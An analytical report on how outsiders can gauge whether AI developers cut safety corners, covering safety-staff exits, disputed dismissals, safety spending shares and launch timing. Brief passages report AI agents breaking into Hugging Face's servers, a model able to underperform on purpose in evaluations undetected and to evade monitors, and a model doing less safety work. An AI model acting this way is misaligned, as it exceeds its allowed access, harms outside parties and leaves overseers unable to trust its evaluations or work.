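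Robinson's complaint was the most closely related to his job, since he prepared safety reports for launches and objected to the pace of launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI thrives by trial and error, and that this method "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the systems become more capable. He described himself as one of the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. In Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he repeated that OpenAI's culture was broken.

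An observer should check a complaint like Robinson's against the 12 launches he worked on. If testing windows were shorter or corrections to system cards were more frequent in the later launches, records he did not write would support his account.

### Closed teams

A company can disband a safety team without any of its members leaving the company. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products, so a list of departures from Meta would have shown almost no sign of the breakup.

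OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, days after the team's two heads resigned, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that within weeks the company formed a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its leaders, to make recommendations on safety decisions. The committee's task seems to have been rather different from the team's, although Morris described them as the same, because the committee advised on decisions while the team researched how to control future systems.

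In October 2024 OpenAI dissolved a group that advised it on its readiness for AGI, when the group's head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons. He had also warned that a zero-sum attitude to competition makes companies more likely to cut corners on safety, but this was a general argument, not a report of something he had seen OpenAI do.

Closing a safety team is a management decision with a date, so it is easier to establish than the motives for a resignation. Its effect on safety work is harder to judge. An observer can list the team's members on the day it closed and check six months later how many still work on safety and whether they still publish. If most of them do, the company may only have reorganised. If most have moved to products, the company is doing less safety research than it did before.

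### Dismissals

An employer and a dismissed employee each have an account of the dismissal, and the company usually controls the evidence for both. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident in which its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

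OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" that had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published specifics.

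Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he heard that he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She wrote that she had needed access to that inbox for her work and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

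Later reports added details that fit both accounts. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A company hunting for a leak would find that suspicious, but it is also an ordinary setting on a private messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) places the dismissals after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company may have been unusually alert.

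Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. Testing this would require knowing how OpenAI treated people outside the safety teams who mishandled information in the same way. Safety staff may also break such rules more often than others because their work includes talking to outside evaluators. The accounts of Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 differed in a similar way. OpenAI's official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, while he said the company had told him that his security memo to the board was why he was fired rather than warned.

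Until better evidence appears, the record should list the three as "dismissed, reason disputed" and leave them out of the resignation rate. The dispute is not evidence that OpenAI shortened any test, but it may affect later evidence. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to limit outside auditors. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. If the three are right about the fear, fewer employees will complain in public, and anyone counting complaints could mistake the drop for an improvement. Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, the companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

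### People who stay

Employees who criticise their company while still working there are less likely to be acting on a grievance than those who have left, and their knowledge of the company is current. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe.

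Such a statement would carry more weight at a company that punished it. Hubinger was probably risking little, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Hubinger's remarks also concern the future of the technology, so they are compatible with Anthropic having tested its current models carefully.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for the most advanced development to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The letter is good evidence that worry extends well beyond the people who resign. A single specific warning would still be more useful for measuring corner-cutting than all the signatures.

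Constantin reports on a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

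If this is accurate, it identifies a piece of safety work that OpenAI left undone and gives the reason, which hardly any of the resignations do. But the public account is third-hand, and "on time" does not necessarily mean "before a rival", since a company may set a date because of a promise to customers or a conference. The lawmakers asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

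### Other reasons to leave

Safety researchers have skills that rivals want, and California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks. His complaint may still be sincere, since someone who thinks a company neglects safety would naturally go where he expects to do the work better. A record of departures should still include the next employer, because if several people leave for the same rival in the same month, the most likely explanation is a recruiting campaign.

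Some people leave to start their own organizations. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence a month after leaving OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that planned to support AI safety research. A boom in funding for safety institutes and startups could empty a company's safety team even if the company treated the team well.

Employees tend to stay until they can sell their shares, so departures are unusually low before a share sale or stock listing and unusually high after it. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. If its staff must wait the customary six months or so to sell, a wave of resignations in mid-2027 would be normal, and the departure rate among other researchers would rise as well. An observer should write this expectation down in advance.

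Disagreement about strategy is harder to separate from corner-cutting because the people involved often treat them as one issue. Kokotajlo told Fortune that his doubts began before November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman and three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risk and the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff. These complaints are about who governs the company and what it publishes, and they would count as a shortfall only where it had promised to govern or publish differently.

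The cases in the table all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but this doesn't show that Google, Meta and xAI treat their safety staff better. A company with a small safety team has few people to lose, and employees who never expected their company to put safety first will complain less when it doesn't. Public resignations may even mean that a company hired people who cared about safety.

### What people who leave may say

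Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The agreement had no end date, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists reported the terms, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreement. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, risking shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

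Terms like these distort the record, because people who say nothing may have no complaint or may be unable to afford to voice one. The observer should therefore record their reason for leaving as "not disclosed" and check again a year or two later, when the terms may have changed. The terms also make the complaints that do appear more credible, because someone who gives up money to speak is probably sincere.

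Confidentiality agreements can still bind staff after a company has released them from a promise not to criticise it. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of what their companies had done wrong. This could be because of the agreements or because they had few details to offer. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

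The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it covers illegal conduct, while much of what worried the signatories was legal. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by letting employees report a large developer's breach of its own safety framework as a breach of the law. The act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

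These protections apply mainly to reports to public authorities or inside the company. They wouldn't clearly protect an employee who posts on X, talks to a journalist or tells an outside evaluator more than the company allows. As a pretraining researcher, Coxon probably fell outside SB 53's special protection anyway. Better legal protection could even reduce what the public hears, if employees who would once have resigned publicly file a confidential report instead. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports received under the act. Because the summary will be anonymous and combined, an observer may learn how many safety employees reported concerns but not which company they worked for.

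## Share of spending that goes to safety

The share of its budget that a developer spends on safety may be the number outsiders want most, but it is the hardest of the five signals to measure. Launch dates and system cards are public, while a spending share has to come from internal accounts. Companies usually divide those accounts into categories such as research, sales and administration, with no line for safety, so some developers may not know the figure themselves.

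The laws and joint pledges that apply to frontier developers don't set a minimum share of spending for safety, so an observer can identify a shortfall only by comparing a developer's share with its past share or what it promised.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the description of its business that an American company must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty doesn't set a level of safety spending.

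Anthropic's filing gives a good view of its total spending. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an account of the filing on a Chinese business site, Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing and infrastructure cost 160% of revenue in 2025 (about $7.3 billion) and 48% in the first half of 2026 (about $7.8 billion).

Huxiu's five headline points cover revenue, profit, customers, computing contracts and safety risks, but none gives the amount spent on safety. Anthropic lists nine safety-related risks, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company had little to tell the public about the risks to everyone else.

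Anthropic has a commercial reason to be careful about disclosing how much of its spending goes to safety. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's warnings to investors that the safety rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors, and that regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than less open rivals. A developer that published its safety share would risk the same scrutiny.

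Companies may also understate their safety spending to investors and overstate it to legislators. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows Anthropic, concludes in the close reading *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company.

### Defining the ratio

The safety share is the amount of a resource that a developer uses for safety work divided by the total amount it uses over the same period. The resource can be money, computing power or people, and the share can differ considerably depending on which is measured.

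Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year, $7 billion of it on computing, and employs 4,000 people. It spends $200 million on research into controlling its models and on tests for dangerous abilities. Of this, $130 million pays for 240 staff and $70 million for computing. Safety then receives 2% of the lab's spending, 1% of its computing budget and 6% of its staff. The share is largest when measured in people because the staff who train new models each use far more computing power than the safety staff do.

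The share also depends on the total you choose. If the same lab spends $4 billion on research and development and the rest on serving customers and running the business, its $200 million in safety spending is 5% of the research budget. That percentage better reflects how the lab divides its effort between making models safer and making them more capable.

The definition of safety makes the biggest difference. The lab also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, protects them from thieves, and monitors live use for signs of danger. Each row of the table adds one of these to the work that counts:

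| Work that counts as safety | Cost added | Total | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling models, tests for dangerous abilities | $200 million | $200 million | 2% |
| Also training models to refuse requests | $400 million | $600 million | 6% |
| Also security | $500 million | $1.1 billion | 11% |
| Also live monitoring | $900 million | $2 billion | 20% |

Both the lab's claim of 20% and its critics' figure of 2% could be accurate, depending on whether the three additions count as safety spending. All three reduce danger, but the lab would do some of this work even if it cared only about profit. Customers dislike products that embarrass them, and any company with valuable secrets pays for security.

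Real developers do all of this work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation of the company's development systems, encryption of checkpoints, training against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and automated attacks on its own model. OpenAI also monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no amounts.

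Some of the work on that list has no separate cost to report. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in the pretraining data and in how it graded the model's answers in later training. Those changes were part of the same training run that made the model more capable, so an accountant could defend counting all or none of that run as safety spending. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones, so the same work improved both the product and its safety.

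An observer should therefore publish both a narrow and a broad figure and state what each includes. The narrow figure is better for comparing companies because it leaves out most of the work they would do anyway. Either figure can track one company over time, but only if its definition stays the same. If the invented lab had started its live monitoring this year, its broad share would have risen from about 12% to 20% while its research on controlling models stayed the same.

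### OpenAI's 20% promise

The best-known attempt to hold a developer to a safety share involves OpenAI. In July 2023, the company set up its Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI closed the team ten months later.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

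A later New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. The summary doesn't specify whether this is a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023 or of what it had later.

These reports agree, although they may rely on some of the same people. Kahn's sources were anonymous, mostly because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Leike publicly complained about a lack of computing power when he resigned, which supports their accounts.

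OpenAI worded the promise so loosely that even the team could not tell how much computing power it was due. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. OODA Loop, a technology news site, made the promise sound larger by describing it as 20% of the company's computing resources and leaving out the words "secured to date".

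To see how much these readings differ, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year after that:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
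| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| OpenAI's whole capacity | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise gives the team 15 times as much computing as the least generous. An allocation of 1% to 2% in the first year breaks the promise on every reading except the one that leaves most of the computing to the end. OpenAI could have defended itself on that reading, and because it closed the team long before the four years end in July 2027, nobody could see whether a large allocation would have followed.

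Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its capacity. In this example, 20 units are 20% of OpenAI's capacity in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth.

The word "secured" is also a problem because it could include computing power a company has ordered but cannot use yet. Huxiu puts Anthropic's computing contracts and leases at more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years. If Anthropic had promised 20% of its secured computing in October 2026, the promise might have meant about $3 billion a year, based on its spending at the time, or more than $100 billion in total, based on those contracts and leases.

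A checkable promise would name the unit, the total, the schedule, the work that counts and who reports the result. One example is "At least 5% of the chip-hours we use each quarter will go to the following three teams, and our auditor will publish the figure."

The evidence that OpenAI fell short is strong, but it concerns research on future systems rather than the testing of any particular model. The cause is less clear. Kahn's sources did not say that OpenAI needed the chips to stay ahead of a named rival. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence in the company. If they are right, internal politics explains at least part of the shortage. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

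OpenAI's view of safety work was also changing. After Leike left, Altman and Brockman emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing much more than theories about controlling far more powerful ones. If OpenAI moved computing power from theory to testing, it could have broken its promise to the Superalignment team without lowering the overall share it spent on safety.

### Estimating the share from outside

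Without a published figure, an observer can estimate the share of people from the same staff profiles, papers and system cards that help in working out departure rates. The steps are:

1. Write down which job titles count as safety, and keep security and content moderation separate.
2. Search for current employees of the company with those titles, and have two people classify the doubtful ones independently.
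3. Make a second list of safety staff from the authors of the company's recent safety papers and the contributors named in its system cards, leaving out anyone who has left.
4. Use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many people both of them missed.
5. Divide by the company's total headcount, from its own statements if possible.

Suppose a search of profiles finds 60 safety staff and a search of papers finds 45, with 30 people on both lists. The profile search found 30 of the 45 authors, or two thirds, so it probably found about two thirds of all safety staff, which would put the total at about 90. At a company of 3,000 people, safety staff would then be about 3% of the workforce.

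This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Researchers who publish probably keep public profiles more often, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate of 90 is likely too low. The count also gives a new graduate the same weight as the head of a team.

Job advertisements show where a company plans to grow. The observer can count open positions on the company's careers page on the same day each quarter, using the same job titles each time. These counts are a poor measure of the share of current staff who work on safety. If a company with 20 safety staff out of 520 advertises ten safety jobs and 50 others, safety makes up 17% of its advertisements but 4% of its staff. Filling every position would raise the staff share to about 5%. Some advertisements also stay up for months without a vacancy, and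 others cover several hires.

Paper counts are a weaker guide to safety spending because developers tend to publish their safety research and keep their best methods for building more capable models secret. If 30 of the 50 papers a company published last year were about safety, safety almost certainly made up far less than 60% of its research. A team can also keep publishing while it is short of resources. The Superalignment team published its experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one in December 2023, when, according to Kahn's sources, it was struggling to get chips and could not pursue its more ambitious ideas.

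Journalists sometimes report the size of a team. Kahn put the Superalignment team at about 25 people in May 2024, after its two heads had left. If OpenAI had 1,000 employees then, the team made up 2.5% of them, but OpenAI's full safety share would be higher, since other groups tested its products and trained its models to refuse requests. In August 2024, Fortune named eight more researchers who had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Such lists help an observer work out who was on a team, but they give only a minimum, because reporters name the people readers are likely to have heard of.

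A common weakness of these estimates is that almost all of them count people. Someone tracking OpenAI's safety staff through profiles and papers in early 2024 would have seen a team of respectable size publishing research, but would probably have missed its shortage of computing power, which leaves hardly any public trace.

### Shares that economists assume

Economic models of the AI race need a figure for the safety share to produce numerical results, and economists usually assume one. In Gan's November 2026 model, each company puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety, leaving 45% for customers. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any company's behaviour.

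The assumption matters because the safety share determines how fast a company learns to make its models safe. In Gan's main scenario, the speed of learning relative to a company with a 5% share is

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 0.05)

where *s* is the safety share. Half of the learning happens without any computing power set aside for it, and the other half has diminishing returns. A company with a 2% share learns at about 82% of the normal speed, and one with a 20% share at 150%. The invented lab, which spends 2% or 20% depending on the definition, could be either.

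Gan also calculates that requiring every company to raise its safety share to 25% would lower the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. If the companies instead agreed on how much computing power to spend on making models more capable, the probability would fall to about 4%, because they would take much longer to reach each new level of ability. The 75% is an assumption, but if the model is roughly right, the safety share is less important to track than the computing power spent on capabilities.

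### A falling share of a growing budget

In Gan's model, a company's computing power doubles every six months. A company that keeps its safety share at 5% therefore has eight times as much computing power for safety after a year and a half, but in the main scenario it learns no faster about safety, because the rate of learning depends only on the share. This might be right if stronger models are harder to make safe, so that the work grows as fast as the budget. If a given experiment teaches researchers the same thing whatever the company spends elsewhere, the amount would be the better measure.

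A fast-growing company's safety spending can rise in dollars while falling as a share of computing costs or revenue, so a critic and a company spokesperson could reach opposite conclusions from accurate figures. Suppose Anthropic had spent $500 million on safety in 2025 and $375 million in the first half of 2026. These two amounts are invented, but the computing costs and revenue used here come from its filing. Monthly safety spending would have risen by half, but it would have fallen from 6.8% to 4.8% of the computing bill and from 10.9% to 2.3% of revenue.

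Revenue is a particularly bad denominator for safety spending because it can grow so quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. To keep safety spending at a constant share of revenue, the company would have had to raise it by 45% in three months. Huxiu reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. Staff numbers therefore grew far more slowly than revenue, and safety staff as a share of all staff would have been a much steadier measure.

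Whether a falling share is a bad sign depends on the type of safety work. Testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge costs about the same whether a million people use it or a hundred million, so its share of the budget should fall as sales grow. The cost of live monitoring grows with use, so if its share of the cost of serving customers falls, the company has either found a cheaper method or started monitoring less. The observer should find out which happened and check whether each new model gets as much testing as the last.

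The share can also rise without any additional safety work. A company that halves its training budget after a bad year and keeps its safety budget the same will report a higher safety share.

### Equal spending, unequal work

Developers now give much of their research to AI models, and a model may not work equally hard on everything. In its overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model could underperform on purpose in evaluations without being detected. This means a developer might not notice if a model held back on safety research. It isn't evidence that Astra does so in ordinary safety research, because OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors in these tests.

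Suppose a model completes half as many safety tasks as other research tasks with the same computing power. If a lab used this model for all its research and reported spending 10% of its research budget on safety, safety would make up only about 5% of the completed work. The lab would have to double its safety spending to get as much safety work done as it would if the model were equally productive at both.

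A lower completion rate could also mean that the safety tasks were harder. To tell the difference, the developer would have to give the model the same tasks under both descriptions, which an outsider usually can't do with the developer's internal work.

A developer could pay for the safety work it promised, report the spending honestly and still do less of that work than it promised, without anyone there deciding to cut corners. This would still be a shortfall by the definition used here, but competition would not explain it unless the developer noticed the gap and released the model anyway to keep up with a rival.

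## Launch timing and whether competition is the cause

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The timing looks deliberate, but several developers now launch models all year round, so an observer has to work out how many launches would fall close together by chance.

### Counting launches near a rival's

The observer should settle four things before looking at any dates:

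1. Which day counts as the launch. The first day the public could use the model, free or paid, works here as it does for system cards.
2. Which companies count as rivals, and which of their models. "The flagship models of these five companies" is a usable rule. "Important launches" is not, because a launch seems more important once another has followed it.
3. How many days either side of a launch count as near. Three days either side makes a seven-day window.
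4. Which period to cover, so that the count doesn't begin and end with the most suspicious cases.

The choice of launch date can change the result. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but a limited group of organisations got it first and paying users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic had published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Astra falls inside the three-day window if launch means access for the invited organisations, but may fall outside it if launch means access for paying users.

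The observer then counts the company's hits, meaning launches with at least one rival launch inside the window, and compares the total with chance. Suppose rivals launch 24 flagship models a year on random days. Each has a 7 in 365 chance of landing in a given seven-day window, so the chance that the window contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 7/365)²⁴ ≈ 37%

A company that ignored its rivals would still average three or four hits in every ten launches. It would score six or more about 12% of the time and seven or more about 3.7% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, seven hits in ten is the lowest score that would be unlikely to occur by chance.

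Wider windows include more real reactions but also more coincidences:

| Window | Chance that one launch is a hit | Hits needed in ten launches | Chance of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 6% | 3 | 2% |
| Three days either side | 37% | 7 | 4% |
| Seven days either side | 63% | 10 | 1% |

With a week either side, even nine hits in ten would happen by luck about 7% of the time.

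Twenty-four rival launches a year is a realistic figure. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI released at least seven flagship models in its numbered series, or one about every nine weeks. Four rivals at that pace would launch 22 a year. At the same pace, ten launches by one company would take more than a year and a half to collect, and the test would still be weak, because a company that deliberately timed half its launches around rivals and left the rest to chance would reach seven hits only about 61% of the time.

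Launches also cluster, which the simple calculation ignores. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Even without watching each other, developers may avoid the same holidays, aim for the same conferences or receive new chips at about the same time. If two thirds of all launches fell in the same four months of the year, a company that ignored its rivals would score a hit 48% of the time instead of 37%. Seven or more hits in ten would then happen by chance about 14% of the time.

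A shuffling test deals with this. The observer keeps the rivals' dates fixed, moves each of the company's launches by a random number of days, up to six weeks either way, and counts the hits. After repeating this 10,000 times in a spreadsheet or short program, the observer checks how often the shuffled dates produced at least as many hits as the real ones. The shuffled launches stay in roughly the same season, so busy months no longer make it look as if the company is responding to its rivals.

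A high count doesn't show who reacted to whom. When two companies launch two days apart, both launches are counted, even though one company may have set its date months earlier. The record should therefore include the day each company first announced or leaked its launch date.

### How a fixed date squeezes testing

Launch dates matter for safety because the final tests need a finished model. A developer might plan to finish training four weeks before launch, giving evaluators 20 business days, and then overrun by two weeks. If the launch can move, the evaluators keep their 20 days. If the developer insists on launching before a rival's conference, the evaluators get ten, even if nobody at the company has decided that testing matters less.

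Any fixed launch date puts pressure on safety testing, including one promised to a customer. An observer therefore needs evidence that the developer cut testing to meet the date and, separately, that it chose the date because of a rival.

The evidence on the first point is good for GPT-4o. In July 2024 The Washington Post (republished in the Sun Journal) cited three anonymous people who said that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The staff fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework.

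A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that they took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed in the weeks before launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

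The figure of five business days therefore understates the effort. But the team also had to warn the internal group that reviews the results that it would have limited time to analyse them, so the short schedule affected the review as well as the tests. The most damaging evidence is the team member's comment, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. OpenAI had promised the White House to test its models, without saying for how long, so a one-week test did not break that promise.

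The evidence on the second point is much weaker. The Post's sources blamed a date set by OpenAI's leaders and did not mention Google. A launch on a random day has only about a 2% chance of falling within three days of one particular annual event. But people could equally have noticed afterwards that a launch fell near a Microsoft or Apple event, and with ten such events a year, the chance of falling that close to at least one is 18%. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, also described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a product's shipping date. OpenAI may have habitually set tight dates regardless of what its rivals were doing.

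### GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3

The competitive pressure is much better documented for GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, saying OpenAI would put more resources into improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its advertising plans (Fortune, 2025, citing The Information). Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the company was racing to answer Google with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

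OpenAI denied that Gemini had determined the release date. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". The company had worked on the model for many months. OpenAI's executives also said that selected customers had been testing it for "several weeks". Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean the model was complete before the code red.

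This defence is stronger against the code red as a cause than against Gemini 3. GPT-5.2 came out ten days after Altman's memo but 23 days after Google's launch, so customers could have tested it for three weeks and still started after Gemini 3 appeared. Customers such as Notion and Zoom were testing how well the model worked, and they may have had an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

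Neither account shows what happened to safety testing. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. METR's list of evaluation reports doesn't include GPT-5.2, so the list can't be used to compare how long METR had with that model and with the previous one. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2 as a large update, for which less testing would be harder to justify than for a small one. On OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 four months earlier.

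GPT-5.2 would not count as a hit, because it came out almost three weeks after the window around Gemini 3 closed. A three-day window suits attempts to upstage a launch whose date the company knows, but it misses a company that is surprised by a rival and hurries out its next model. An observer can look for hurried releases in the gaps between a company's own launches. The gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 was the shortest in OpenAI's run of seven flagships, which fits a hurried response but also fits a model that happened to be ready.

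### Whether testing shrinks under pressure

A direct way to look for a race effect is to compare testing windows just after a rival's launch with those at quieter times. METR's figures for OpenAI allow a small comparison. Three of the models launched within three days of a rival's flagship: GPT-4.5 (after Claude 3.7 Sonnet), GPT-5 (after Claude Opus 4.1) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (after Gemini 3 Pro). METR had 5, 15 and 10 business days to test them, an average of 10. Two others, o1-preview and o3, did not launch so close to a rival's flagship, and METR had 5 and 15 business days to test them, also an average of 10.

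This gives no sign of a race effect, but with only five launches, a large effect could go undetected. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI knew when its rivals would launch. If it didn't, a rival's launch the day before its own came too late to affect the testing.

A better version would look at each time a company takes a clear lead on an independent index of capability, and compare every other developer's next testing window with the median of its previous three or four. Automation might be shortening windows everywhere, so a comparison group is needed, which can be releases in months when nobody took the lead. If windows shrink equally in both groups, a rival's lead is not the cause.

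The next step is to check whether testing time shrinks more at companies that are further behind. Suppose two developers each give evaluators 15 business days, and then a rival's advance leaves one slightly behind and the other far behind. The first now gives 13 days and the second gives eight. Better tools may have saved each developer two days, but the other five days cut by the second need another explanation, such as pressure to catch up.

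Another possibility is that the second developer's models are less capable and need less testing. The observer can reduce this problem by comparing models with similar scores on the same index. If a trailing company gives evaluators less time with a model than the leader gave them with an equally capable one, a difference in capability can't explain the gap.

Before doing any of this, the observer should write down what a race would look like, because someone who decides afterwards which pattern counts could call almost any result a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model, the leader takes less care as the runner-up closes in, so competition could shorten testing at leading developers as well as at those behind.

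### What companies say about their rivals

Companies sometimes give competition as a reason in their own documents, so observers don't have to infer it. OpenAI has stated in its safety framework since April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

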